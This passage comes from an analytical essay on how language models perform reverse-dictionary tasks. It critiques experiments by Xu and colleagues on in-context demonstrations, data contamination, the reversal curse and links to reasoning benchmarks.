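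The scores fit the appendix better. Nothing in the prompt reveals which word the shuffle assigned to the query, so a model could match that word only by luck, about once in 1,854 tries, yet Pythia 6.9B scored 52.5%. The very low scores, such as LLaMA2-13B's 0.1%, fit either reading.

If the original word counted, this condition is almost the same as the mispaired one and should give similar scores, but often it does not. Phi-1.5 scored 26.3% here and 6.6% in the mispaired condition, while Pythia 12B scored 33.8% and 46.3%. The results may depend heavily on which wrong words are in the prompt, so small differences between models in either condition mean little.

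### Random labels in other tasks

The collapse is surprising in light of earlier work. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that whether the demonstrations had correct answers hardly mattered. They tested models on 26 datasets with fixed sets of answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review, usually with 16 demonstrations. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the same set lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. When the models predicted the answer directly, as in the reverse-dictionary task, using random English words as labels lowered it by another 5 to 16 points. Demonstrations that no longer paired inputs with answers were about as bad as none, or worse.

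Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what the inputs and answers look like, and that the ability to do the task comes from training. They did not test open-ended generation, but they guessed that correct answers might be unnecessary there too. The mispaired condition comes close to testing this guess, because it keeps the same descriptions, object names and format and changes only the pairing. The guess is fairly accurate for four of the 15 models and wrong for most of the others.

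One possible reason is that a model choosing between "positive" and "negative" can ignore useless demonstrations and rely on what it learned in training, whereas in the reverse-dictionary task it can write any word. Another is that a random choice between two labels is right half the time, while a random word is almost never right. This may matter less, because Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong, and the models usually kept most of the benefit of demonstrations. Labels don't always matter in open-ended tasks, however. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), models wrote hypotheses about labelled examples, and wrong labels mostly changed the results by less than 3%.

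Pan and colleagues tested models with up to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy rose with model size and the number of demonstrations when the demonstrations had correct labels, but stayed about the same when the labels were random.

Larger models can even learn a rule that contradicts what they know. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and vice versa. When every label was reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was mostly applying the reversed rule, which it could do only by telling the two kinds of input apart. Small models changed their answers much less.

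Reversed labels still follow a rule, while mispaired words follow none. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) makes a similar distinction and reports that all the tested models could learn reversed labels on some tasks. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After eight reversed demonstrations, its accuracy on film reviews was 47.4%, down from 92.5% with correct ones, so it had stopped giving the usual answers without fully adopting the reversed rule. He also reports that models "override" the meaning of labels 0% of the time, but his definition guarantees this result because it requires an answer to match both the true label and the reversed one.

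Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it less likely to adopt a reversed rule. Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% with reversed labels, but the instruction-trained versions never did clearly worse than guessing. The reverse-dictionary studies used base models, so chatbots might be less affected by mispaired words.

### A wrong answer to copy

In the 2025 conflict test, Xu and colleagues included a wrong answer to the query in the prompt, which a mispaired prompt does not do. They paired the query's description with a misleading label, added correct demonstrations for other objects, and then gave the description again as the query. The label was a capital letter (excluding "A" and "I", which are also words), a random string of lowercase letters about as long as an English word, or the name of another object. They counted how often the model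 reproduced the label and how often it gave the right word.

With the misleading example alone, a prompt looks like this:

```
a small very thin pancake ⇒ Q
a small very thin pancake ⇒
```

"Q" is a sensible continuation, because it followed the same description just before, and an induction head would favour it. Nothing in the prompt says that the task is to name things. With two correct demonstrations, the prompt becomes:

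```
a domesticated descendant of the wolf ⇒ dog
a small very thin pancake ⇒ Q
a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa ⇒ giraffe
a small very thin pancake ⇒
```

Now there is a case for either answer. The second line supports "Q", while the first and third suggest that the answer should name the thing described, which supports "crepe". Different kinds of model would behave differently:

| How the model answers | Misleading example alone | Many correct examples added |
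|---|---|---|
| Always gives the word it has stored for the description | crepe | crepe |
| Always copies what followed the same description | Q | Q |
| Uses the whole prompt to decide | Q | crepe |

LLaMA3-70B behaved like the model in the last row. With all three kinds of label, it copied the label when the prompt contained only the misleading example, and shifted gradually to the right word as the number of correct examples grew.

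So LLaMA3-70B does not only copy, and it is not what Xu and colleagues call a lookup table, which rigidly maps descriptions to words. But a less rigid lookup would also fit the results. A model could have stored the definition of "crepe" with the word, and the rest of the prompt could determine whether it retrieves that word or copies the label.

An earlier experiment shows how strongly models can tend to copy from the prompt. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) put a test review among the demonstrations with the wrong label. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gave that wrong label 73.9% of the time, and the larger GPT-NeoX did so 81.7% of the time. But these were older models, and the wrong label was one of only two possible answers, so it did not stand out the way a "Q" does among "dog" and "giraffe". The fairest comparison is therefore with the prompts that used the name of another object,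 which LLaMA3-70B also overcame.

Xu and colleagues also tested prompts that paired the repeated description with its correct word, so copying and inference both led to "crepe". LLaMA3-70B's accuracy fell slightly as they added other examples, and ended up below its average on ordinary prompts, which do not contain the answer. A model that mainly copied should have scored close to 100% however many other examples it saw.

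The researchers suggest that the other concepts in the prompt overshadowed the repeated one. A simpler possibility is that the answers in these prompts nearly always differ, so the model learned to expect a new word each time. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) likewise argues that the value of a correct example depends on the other examples and the query.

LLaMA3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, also moved from the label towards the right word. But its accuracy stayed below its level on ordinary prompts, and was especially low when the label was a letter or a random string. Xu and colleagues conclude that the ability to use other concepts in this way emerges in larger models, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that.

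### Related concepts or a clearer rule?

Xu and colleagues interpret the shift as evidence that relations among concepts guide the model's inference. A simpler explanation is that each correct example makes it clearer that the task is to name the thing described.

To see how this could work, imagine a reader who is deciding between two rules. Under the naming rule, the word on the right names the thing described, except for a mistake in 1 line out of 100. Under the labelling rule, every description has an arbitrary label, which stays the same if the description returns and happens to be the right name once in 1,000 lines. If the reader starts undecided and sees one misleading line and n correct ones, then

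odds of naming to labelling ≈ 0.01 × (0.99 / 0.001)ⁿ = 0.01 × 990ⁿ.

With no correct lines, the odds are 100 to 1 for labelling, so the reader answers "Q". After one correct line, the odds are about 10 to 1 for naming, and after two, nearly 10,000 to 1. The numbers are invented, but the calculation produces the same kind of shift without using any relation between dogs, giraffes and crepes. LLaMA3-70B shifted more gradually, although an average over many objects can look gradual even if the answer for each object changes suddenly.

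The conflict test cannot separate the two explanations, because the researchers chose the other objects at random and varied only how many there were. They also found that the similarities among the model's vectors became more stable with more demonstrations, but that could also happen because the extra demonstrations made the task clearer.

LLaMA3-8B's trouble with meaningless labels is harder to explain by a clearer rule alone, because letters and random strings stand out among object names and so should be the easiest labels to dismiss. The model may be able to reject "umbrella" because an umbrella is plainly not a pancake, whereas "Q" has no meaning that could conflict with the description. If so, meaning matters through the label's relation to its own description, and the other objects in the prompt need not be involved. Another possible explanation is that unusual strings are easier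 to copy.

A better test would keep the number of correct examples fixed and vary how closely they relate to the query. For "crepe", one prompt could use waffles, omelettes and tortillas, and another could use hammers, giraffes and umbrellas. If the model relies on relations among concepts, the food examples should do more to help it overcome the misleading label. If it only needs a clearer rule, both sets should help about equally. Food examples would also make every food word more likely, so the researchers would have to run both prompts without the line containing the misleading label and compare how much accuracy each loses when that line is added.

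Researchers could also repeat the conflict in a task that has little to do with concepts. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) has a suitable design, in which a model must work out a rule from four examples, one of which is wrong. The tests place the wrong example at each of the four positions. The models fail without demonstrations but succeed with correct ones, so they cannot be relying on stored answers. Researchers could make the query repeat the wrong example's input, then add correct examples as in the conflict test. If models moved from the wrong answer to the rule in the same way as LLaMA3-70B moved from "Q" to "crepe", such a shift would not be evidence for relations among concepts.

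## Is the model inferring the concept, or recalling a definition and its keywords?

A model trained on the line "crepe: a small very thin pancake" could answer the query by recalling that line. Even without the line, it could answer by keyword association, because "thin" and "pancake" often appear near "crepe" in recipes and menus. The comparison with word repetition rules out neither shortcut, and the prompts with misleading labels rule out only a rigid form of recall.

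### Definitions in the training data

WordNet has been free to download since the 1990s, many websites reproduce its definitions, and THINGS is also public. LLaMA3-70B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text, which very probably included many of the test descriptions next to their answers.

Researchers call this data contamination. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes several degrees of it, from exposure to general information about a test to exposure to the test items and their answers. Training on a dictionary entry is the most serious kind, because the entry contains both the description and the word. *WinoWhat* also cites findings that lexical tasks are especially prone to memorisation and that larger models memorise more. Larger models' higher reverse-dictionary scores could therefore come partly from memorisation.

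Contamination does not always raise a score much, though. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, compares the model's scores on full benchmarks with its scores on cleaned versions. A quarter of the benchmarks had potential contamination above 50%, but most scores hardly changed. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives more reason for concern. When questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, referred to things indirectly, the scores of six models fell by 7.0 points on average, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Some of that drop may be because indirect questions are harder.

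*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a proposal to count a string as memorised if a model can reproduce it from a shorter prompt. To test for memorised definitions this way, researchers could give a model a word such as "crepe", laid out as a dictionary entry, and see whether it writes out WordNet's exact definition. They could then compare its reverse-dictionary accuracy on the definitions it can and cannot recite.

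### New wording for the same objects

In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of wording using three new descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote for each THINGS object. With 24 demonstrations, LLaMA3-70B found the right word for 83.00% of the new descriptions, compared with 89.45% of the originals.

A model that had only memorised the original strings would have failed on nearly all the new ones. MS-LSTM, an older system that had mostly memorised its dictionary, did roughly that. LLaMA3-70B kept about 93% of its score, so recall of the exact strings cannot be the main explanation for its performance.

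But the new descriptions were not independent of the old ones. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 both the word and the existing description, and asked for definitions that "vary in linguistic forms" and leave out the word itself. GPT-3.5 could have complied by rearranging the same keywords. "A pancake that is small and very thin", for instance, is worded differently but keeps every keyword. The researchers checked the descriptions by hand for diversity, but they do not report how many of the original words were kept. GPT-3.5 was presumably trained on dictionaries as well, so it might have reproduced a definition from a different dictionary, which LLaMA3-70B could also have been trained on.

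The 6.45-point drop is also hard to interpret. The model may do worse partly because it can't recall the new descriptions, but those descriptions could also fit their objects less precisely, since GPT-3.5 was told to be concise. Asking people to name the objects from both sets would help separate the two explanations. If people also scored about six points lower on the new set, recall would explain little of the model's drop.

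Descriptions that people write from scratch are a better control. LLaMA2-13B did nearly as well on one such set, Hill200, as on THINGS. But researchers have used Hill200 since 2015, so its descriptions may also be in the training data.

### Shuffled words

Xu and colleagues also shuffled 30%, 60% or all of the words in the original descriptions. A fully shuffled query might look like this:

```
pancake very a thin small ⇒
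```

LLaMA3-70B still scored 77.52% when every word was shuffled, 12 points (about 13%) below its usual score. In 2024, Xu and colleagues had reported an 18% drop for smaller models.

They conclude that the models tolerate some noise but are "at least sensitive to linguistic structures" when they combine words. The drop does rule out the simplest kind of keyword system. Such a system adds up how strongly each word t in the description D points to a candidate answer w:

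score(w) = Σ a(t, w), for all t in D

The sum is the same in any order, so shuffling would not affect this system. LLaMA3-70B lost 12 points, although some of that drop may come from the strangeness of the text rather than the missing structure.

The 87% that survived is harder to explain if the model needs the structure of the description. Older systems show how much a program can do with keywords alone. *Implementing a Reverse Dictionary, based on word definitions, using a Node-Graph Architecture* (2016) describes a program that links every word to the words whose definitions contain it. These links lead from "son of my parents" to "brother", but they would also lead there from "parents of my son", which describes different people. Hill and colleagues' network also did about as well when it ignored word order as when it used it.

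However, a model might put the shuffled words back in order. Five words have 120 possible orders, but few make a sensible phrase, and most people could work out what "pancake very a thin small" means. A stronger model should be better at this, which fits LLaMA3-70B's smaller loss. A model that restores the order may still be using the description's structure, even though the researchers removed it. The score on shuffled descriptions therefore can't show how much the model relies on structure in normal ones.

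Word order also matters little in most of the test items. "A pin for holding a hat" describes a hatpin, and shuffling the words does not produce a description of another familiar object. Kinship terms would be a better test. "The mother of one's father" and "the father of one's mother" contain the same words, but the first describes a grandmother and the second a grandfather. A system that only adds up keywords must give the same answer to both. THINGS has no such items because Hebart and colleagues excluded people in roles.

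It is also debatable whether using keywords is a shortcut, since a set of clues can be enough to infer which thing someone means. In the story about the hike, the listener thinks of a porcupine because of the spikes and the woods, and would probably do so whichever clue came first. The shuffling result is a bigger problem for the claim that the models build up the meaning of a phrase from its grammar. Xu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their design does not let them analyze this in depth.

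### The reversal curse

Dictionaries give the word first and then the definition, but a reverse-dictionary query gives the description first. The order matters a great deal to language models. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on made-up facts about made-up people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 of the facts the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, then answered questions in both directions:

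| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training with the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when given a description. Yet models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they store facts during training. Training on "A, then B" raises the probability of B after A, but doesn't necessarily raise the probability of A after B.

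The reversal curse persists in models trained to predict the next token. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that even trillions of tokens do not remove it, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. The same problem occurs when researchers edit single facts in a model. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (a different group from the reverse-dictionary researchers) found that an edited LLaMA-3 8B recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the original direction and 0.88% in reverse. With a method that supplied the new fact in the prompt, it recalled 51.78% in reverse.

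Models do better on reversal tasks with other kinds of training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports raising a 1-billion-parameter model's score from near zero to 50% by changing only its training data.

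Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what makes such methods work. On made-up celebrities, Gemma-3 4B scored near 0% after ordinary training and 45.0% after training to fill in hidden parts of each sentence. When the researchers never hid the names, so the model never had to infer a name from a description, the score fell back to 0%.

At first sight, all this is strong evidence that recall doesn't explain the reverse-dictionary results. LLaMA3-70B scored 89%, when it should have scored close to zero if it had been trained on the definitions only in dictionary order, with each word before its definition, and had no other information to use.

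The argument is weaker than it looks, because training text also contains many descriptions that come before the word they describe. Crossword lists, quizzes and flashcards put the description first, and so do phrases like "thin pancakes called crepes". Berglund and colleagues point out that both orders of a fact often appear in the same document. Even a dictionary entry can contain both. WordNet's entry for the animal sense of "dog" ends with the example "the dog barked all night", so a model training on that entry has to predict "dog" soon after the definition.

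So, given the reversal curse, models probably don't earn most of their score by simply recalling entries that put the word first, but they could still be recalling text that puts the description first. Rare words have less text of this kind, which could be one reason models find them less often. The curse also limits what the recitation test could show, because a model might recite WordNet's definition of "crepe" perfectly and still be unable to use that memory to get from the definition to the word.

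Reversing a definition is not always valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states that if a model is trained on a fact A R B, a fair test requires the model to produce A given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. Merely swapping A and B may not produce a fair test. "A 12 gauge is a type of shotgun" does not imply that a type of shotgun is a 12 gauge, so a model that fails to reverse a vague definition like this one has not made a mistake.

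Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the vectors in the models that had learned to reverse facts. The vectors for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and the researchers conclude that the models had stored two separate entries. This counts against the idea that a model uses a single concept of a crepe both to define the word and to find it. But the facts in the study linked arbitrary names to arbitrary descriptions, whereas a model has read about crepes in many contexts, so its knowledge of them may be better connected.

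A model that reads backwards could be used to test for recall. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one model from left to right and another from right to left on the same text. Given "is the author of Harry Potter", the right-to-left model supplied "J.K. Rowling". It reads a dictionary entry from the definition back to the word, the same direction as the reverse-dictionary task. If success on the task comes mainly from memorised dictionary entries, the right-to-left model should do better than the left-to-right model. It would start at a disadvantage, however, because its 7-billion-parameter version scored 39.06% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 57.28% for the left-to-right model.

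### New clues for old words

A simpler way to rule out recall is to test a model on descriptions written after its training ended. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024) applies this control to cryptic crosswords, whose clues combine a definition with wordplay. The new clues were all published after May 20, 2024, later than the training data of any model in the study. None of the answers to the new clues from *The Guardian* appeared in the study's other cryptic crossword data.

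| Model | Older *Guardian* clues | New *Guardian* clues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.7% | 18.5% |

The models did about as well on the new clues as on the old ones, so it is very unlikely that they relied on memorised clues. But the scores are low, especially for Llama 3 70B, and cryptic clues are deliberately misleading, so the result may not carry over to plain definitions. Researchers could easily adapt the design by asking people to describe a few hundred familiar objects, then testing a model whose training ended before the descriptions were written.

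### New words

New words are a less clean control, because a model may understand the description but never have seen the word in training. In *NEO-BENCH* (2024), models did worse on new words than on existing ones, though larger models handled new words better. Ciaccio, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta (2025), in *Evaluating Lexical Proficiency in Neural Language Models*, measured this gap on an Italian reverse-dictionary task.

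They trained four fairly small models on about 80,000 pairs of definitions and words, mostly from the Italian Wiktionary. They then tested the models on 4,485 dictionary items held back from training, and on 100 words that entered dictionaries after 2020, when the models' original training text ended. Each new word appeared fewer than five times in a 10% sample of that text. For each definition, a model produced 100 candidate words and ranked them by probability.

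| Model (parameters) | Dictionary words, first guess | Dictionary words, top 100 | New words, first guess | New words, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT5-small (60 million) | 29% | 53% | 6% | 13% |
| IT5-base (220 million) | 37% | 66% | 9% | 21% |
| MT5-base (580 million) | 33% | 57% | 8% | 18% |
| IT5-large (738 million) | 39% | 69% | 10% | 27% |

The best model's accuracy fell from 39% to 10%. Recall could explain some of the drop, since the held-back definitions may have been in the web text used in the models' original training. But to get a new word right, a model often has to coin exactly the form that Italian speakers chose. For a word meaning the ability to express oneself in a conversational style, the answer was "conversevolezza", and IT5-large proposed "conversalità", which is wrong but hardly evidence that the model missed the meaning.

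Ciaccio and colleagues' third test had no single correct answer. GPT-4o invented 100 things and defined them, the models coined names for them, and five native speakers rated how well each name fitted its definition on a scale from 1 to 5. IT5-large averaged 3.37 and IT5-small 3.06. GPT-4o averaged 3.86, perhaps helped by having written the definitions. For dissonant sounds made by seismic waves, IT5-large coined "sismofonia" ("seismophony"). The researchers discarded any name found in a list of about 4.6 million existing words, so the models were not simply recalling the names.

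Even when a model cannot have recalled an answer, it may not have inferred the concept. In the same study, models had to supply acronyms for made-up organisations. For "istituto di cucina computazionale" (institute of computational cooking), IT5-large correctly answered "icc", while IT5-small answered "iso", an acronym that already exists. No model could have memorised "icc" as the answer, but a model can produce it from the first letters of the words without any idea of what such an institute would do.

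Compound words raise a similar problem in ordinary reverse-dictionary tests. A model can assemble "hatpin" from "a pin for holding a hat" without knowing what a hatpin looks like. Ciaccio and colleagues removed definitions that contained the whole target word, and Xu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 not to use the word itself, but both rules still allow parts of it. The Italian models did best on dictionary words made of exactly two tokens, possibly because their parts offer clues. Researchers could check how much this matters by dropping every item whose description shares a part with its answer and recalculating the score.

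Prior knowledge of a word can also interfere with a model's use of its definition. Kim and colleagues asked models how Korean words had been formed, with and without their definitions. A definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for words newer than the model's training data, but by only 3.3 points for older ones. With definitions, the models did slightly better on the new words (59.3%) than on the old (57.2%). Kim and colleagues suggest that a model keeps its earlier analysis of a familiar word even when given the correct definition.

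### Invented words and decisive differences

If the prompt defines an invented word, the model has no earlier memory of that word. *WinoDict* (2022) uses sentences in which one word determines what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. *WinoDict* replaces the decisive word with an invented one and gives its definition.

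Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did much better with the original words than with invented words and their definitions. It did better when the prompt gave a synonym instead of a definition, and worse when the prompt assigned a new meaning to an existing word. So a definition in the prompt was a poor substitute for what the model had learned about a word in training. PaLM is an old model, and the result is only indirect evidence about reverse dictionaries because the task is to use a word rather than find one.

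A reverse-dictionary version could deal with recall and keywords together:

```
A dax is a brush for cleaning bottles. A wug is a bottle for storing brushes.
a container that holds tools for scrubbing ⇒
```

The model cannot have memorised the answer, "wug". Both definitions mention brushes and bottles, so adding up associations would not help much, and the model has to work out which object holds the other.

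Real words can provide similar pairs. "A seat for one person with a back" is a chair, and "a seat for one person without a back" is a stool. The descriptions differ only in "with" and "without", and "without" has no particular association with stools, so a model that relies on "seat" and "back" would probably answer "chair" both times. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger used closely matched sentences in *COMPS* (2023) to test what models know about the properties of things, but no reverse-dictionary study seems to have used descriptions that differ in one decisive word. Such a study would need newly written descriptions, because dictionaries already define a stool as a seat without a back.

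## Does a good score predict anything beyond the task?

If a model works out what a crepe is from its description, the result should be useful for more than producing the word. The model should treat crepes in much the same way whatever else is in the prompt, and group them with the things that people group them with. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested this mostly by comparing the similarities among a model's vectors rather than the vectors themselves.

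### The same arrangement in every prompt

Two prompts can produce vectors that differ in every number and still arrange the concepts in the same way. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the arrangements. Researchers compute the similarity of every pair of concepts within each set of vectors, then calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. With three concepts there are three pairs:

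| Pair | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| crepe, pancake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| pancake, hammer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| crepe, hammer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The numbers are lower in prompt B than in prompt A, but the order of the pairs is the same, so the correlation is 1. Prompt C reverses the last two pairs. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, then

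ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6(0 + 1 + 1) / (3 × 8) = 0.5.

Xu and colleagues call this correlation the alignment between two sets of vectors. For the THINGS objects, it covers more than a million pairs.

Xu and colleagues used LLaMA3-70B's vectors after 120 demonstrations as the reference. Alignment with these vectors rose from 0.800 after one demonstration to 0.970 after 24, and two other measures showed the same trend. So once the model has a couple of dozen examples, which ones it gets hardly matters. The researchers treat this stability as a sign of abstraction, because the relations among the concepts no longer depend on the details of the prompt.

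Stability is a weak test on its own, though. FastText's word vectors never change, so their alignment across prompts would be exactly 1, but this wouldn't show that FastText infers concepts. Vectors from a word-repetition prompt might be just as stable. The researchers also report that alignment and accuracy correlate at 0.976 as the number of demonstrations grows, but any two quantities that rise with the number of demonstrations will correlate, even if they rise for different reasons.

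No reply to the 2025 paper seems to have appeared, and the nearest thing to a replication has the same lead author. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 74.56% with one demonstration to 87.95% with 24, and its vectors again became more stable. This study also tested whether the model uses the arrangement. The researchers identified a subspace, a limited set of directions in which the vectors vary, that the middle and late layers have in common. They then changed the query so that the model no longer favoured the correct word, and restored only the part of the original vector that lay in the subspace:

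h_patched = h_changed + P(h_original − h_changed)

Here P keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and discards the rest. Around layer 42 of 80, applying P recovered 98% of the lost log-probability of the correct word. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a subspace that encoded only the next word would do the same.

In a more informative experiment, they took the difference between two concepts' vectors in one prompt, applied a rotation learned from other concepts, and added the result to a vector in a second prompt with different demonstrations. This shifted the model's preference from one word towards the other almost as well as a difference taken from the second prompt. The relations among concepts therefore affect the model's answers and carry over between prompts.

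But the model could still find words after the researchers removed the subspace, so it has other ways to find them. The researchers also found similar effects when the model gave antonyms or named the capitals of countries. The input in those tasks is a word or a name, so this kind of structure does not require a description. The researchers did not test word repetition.

### Reasoning benchmarks

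In 2024 Xu and colleagues found that models with higher reverse-dictionary scores also did better on commonsense benchmarks. These are multiple-choice tests with questions such as "Where is a bald eagle safe?", where the correct answer is "wildlife refuge". The researchers added up the log-probabilities a model gave to the tokens of each option and counted the option with the highest total as the model's answer, rather than having it write one.

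A 2025 study used alignment with LLaMA3-70B as the predictor. Models whose arrangement of the THINGS objects was closer to LLaMA3-70B's did better on the reverse-dictionary task (ρ = 0.870) and had higher average accuracy on the benchmarks (ρ = 0.831). Among individual benchmarks, the correlation was lowest for CommonsenseQA (0.693) and highest for the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions (0.856). The estimates are too uncertain to make much of this order, but if a good arrangement of everyday concepts raised the scores, one might have expected CommonsenseQA to rank near the top.

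A simpler explanation is that LLaMA3-70B was the largest model in the study and one of the two trained on the most text, so a model that resembles it is probably large and well trained too. Reverse-dictionary accuracy rises steeply with size (ρ = 0.915), and benchmark scores generally rise with size as well. Many of the "models" are also checkpoints, copies saved partway through training, and the paper's supplement lists 36 of them from only three models. A model gets better at almost everything during training, so a series of checkpoints will produce a correlation between nearly any two abilities.

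Other studies have found that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. For people taking mental tests, the figure is usually 40% to 60%. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, one factor accounts for 75% of the variation.

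A general factor of this kind could produce the whole result. Suppose that alignment (A) and benchmark accuracy (B) each correlate at 0.91 with general ability (G) and have nothing else in common. They would then correlate with each other at 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83, which is the figure that Xu and colleagues found. To see whether anything is left over, one can calculate the partial correlation:

r(A, B given G) = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

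With these invented numbers it is about zero. Xu and colleagues had the sizes of their models and the amounts of training text, so they could have calculated the real value, which might not be zero. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds a single general factor, but some benchmarks with related content remain correlated after controlling for it. If conceptual inference makes its own contribution to reasoning, reverse-dictionary and reasoning scores should also remain correlated after controlling for the general factor.

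An independent study suggests that models with more human-like concepts tend to do better on benchmarks, but not always. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more like a third, using 128 of the THINGS objects. They built a set of vectors from each model's 35,000 answers and compared it with one built from people's judgments. How closely a model matched people had a correlation of 0.74 with its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, but only 0.36 with its score on MuSR, a test of reasoning over stories, and 0.45 with its size. Several open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite scoring much lower than its 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard. The study did not use the reverse-dictionary task, so its results concern the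 broader claim about concepts and reasoning.

The measure is also open to question. Xu and colleagues connect their results with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that better models converge on one shared representation of the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity measures give higher scores to models whose vectors have more dimensions, even when the vectors are unrelated. They estimate this bias by shuffling which vector belongs to which item and recalculating the score. After they corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence on overall structure disappeared, but the similarity in which items were nearest neighbours remained.

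This criticism cannot affect the stability result, because LLaMA3-70B's vectors have the same number of dimensions however many demonstrations the prompt contains. The comparison between models is more vulnerable, since larger models' vectors usually have more dimensions. It is unclear whether the correction would change that comparison much. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) names three measures that lose their trend with model size after the correction, but not the one that Xu and colleagues used.

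### Is it just that good models are good at everything?

In 2024 Xu and colleagues used two grammar benchmarks to test whether general ability could explain the link between reverse-dictionary scores and commonsense reasoning. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. SyntaxGym tests whether the probabilities a model assigns to the next words change with the structure of the sentence so far, as people's expectations do. Scores on these benchmarks did not rise with reverse-dictionary scores, so the researchers concluded that the link with commonsense reasoning does not merely reflect powerful models doing well at every task.

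Nearly all the models had similar grammar scores, which undermines this answer. On SyntaxGym, 13 of the 15 scored between 75.7% and 81.1%, while their reverse-dictionary scores ranged from 46.5% to 78.3%. When scores on one test barely differ, they are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. Among university students, for example, scores on single-digit addition would not correlate with mathematical talent, even though the two are related. Small models probably learn most of the grammar in these benchmarks, which leaves larger ones little room to do better.

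The two exceptions are Falcon-RW 1B and 7B. The larger one named 67.8% of the objects but scored only 20.6% on SyntaxGym and about 60% on BLiMP, where guessing would get 50%. If these scores are accurate, the model can find words for descriptions without knowing much grammar. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on noisy web text explains the low scores. A technical problem seems at least as likely, because a model with so little grammar would have trouble writing an ordinary sentence. For example, the researchers put a start-of-text marker before every sentence, which could lower the scores of models that had rarely or never seen one in training.

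It would be more useful to compare reverse-dictionary scores with scores on a skill that has little to do with concepts but on which models differ widely, such as repeating long strings of random tokens. If reverse-dictionary scores predicted commonsense reasoning much better than these copying scores did, general ability would be a less convincing explanation.

### Reverse-dictionary examples before a different task

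Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. They used ProtoQA, a set of questions that each have many good answers, such as "Name something that you might forget in a hotel room." Three models answered each question 100 times. The researchers ranked each model's answers by frequency and compared the top ten with people's answers, giving more credit for answers that more people gave.

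In the plain condition, the prompt turned the question into an unfinished statement, such as "One thing is". In the other condition, the original question followed reverse-dictionary demonstrations, as if it were another description. The demonstrations were unrelated to hotels or to any of the other questions.

With 24 demonstrations, LLaMA2-13B's score for its ten answers rose from 16.3 to 31.1. People score 73.3 on the same measure. The other two models improved by similar amounts, as the first two columns of scores show:

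| Model | Ten answers, exact match: plain | Ten answers, exact match: 24 demonstrations | Top answer, WordNet match: plain | Top answer, WordNet match: 24 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 15.2 | 29.5 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 17.3 | 29.9 | 21.4 | 18.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 16.3 | 31.1 | 25.8 | 25.4 |

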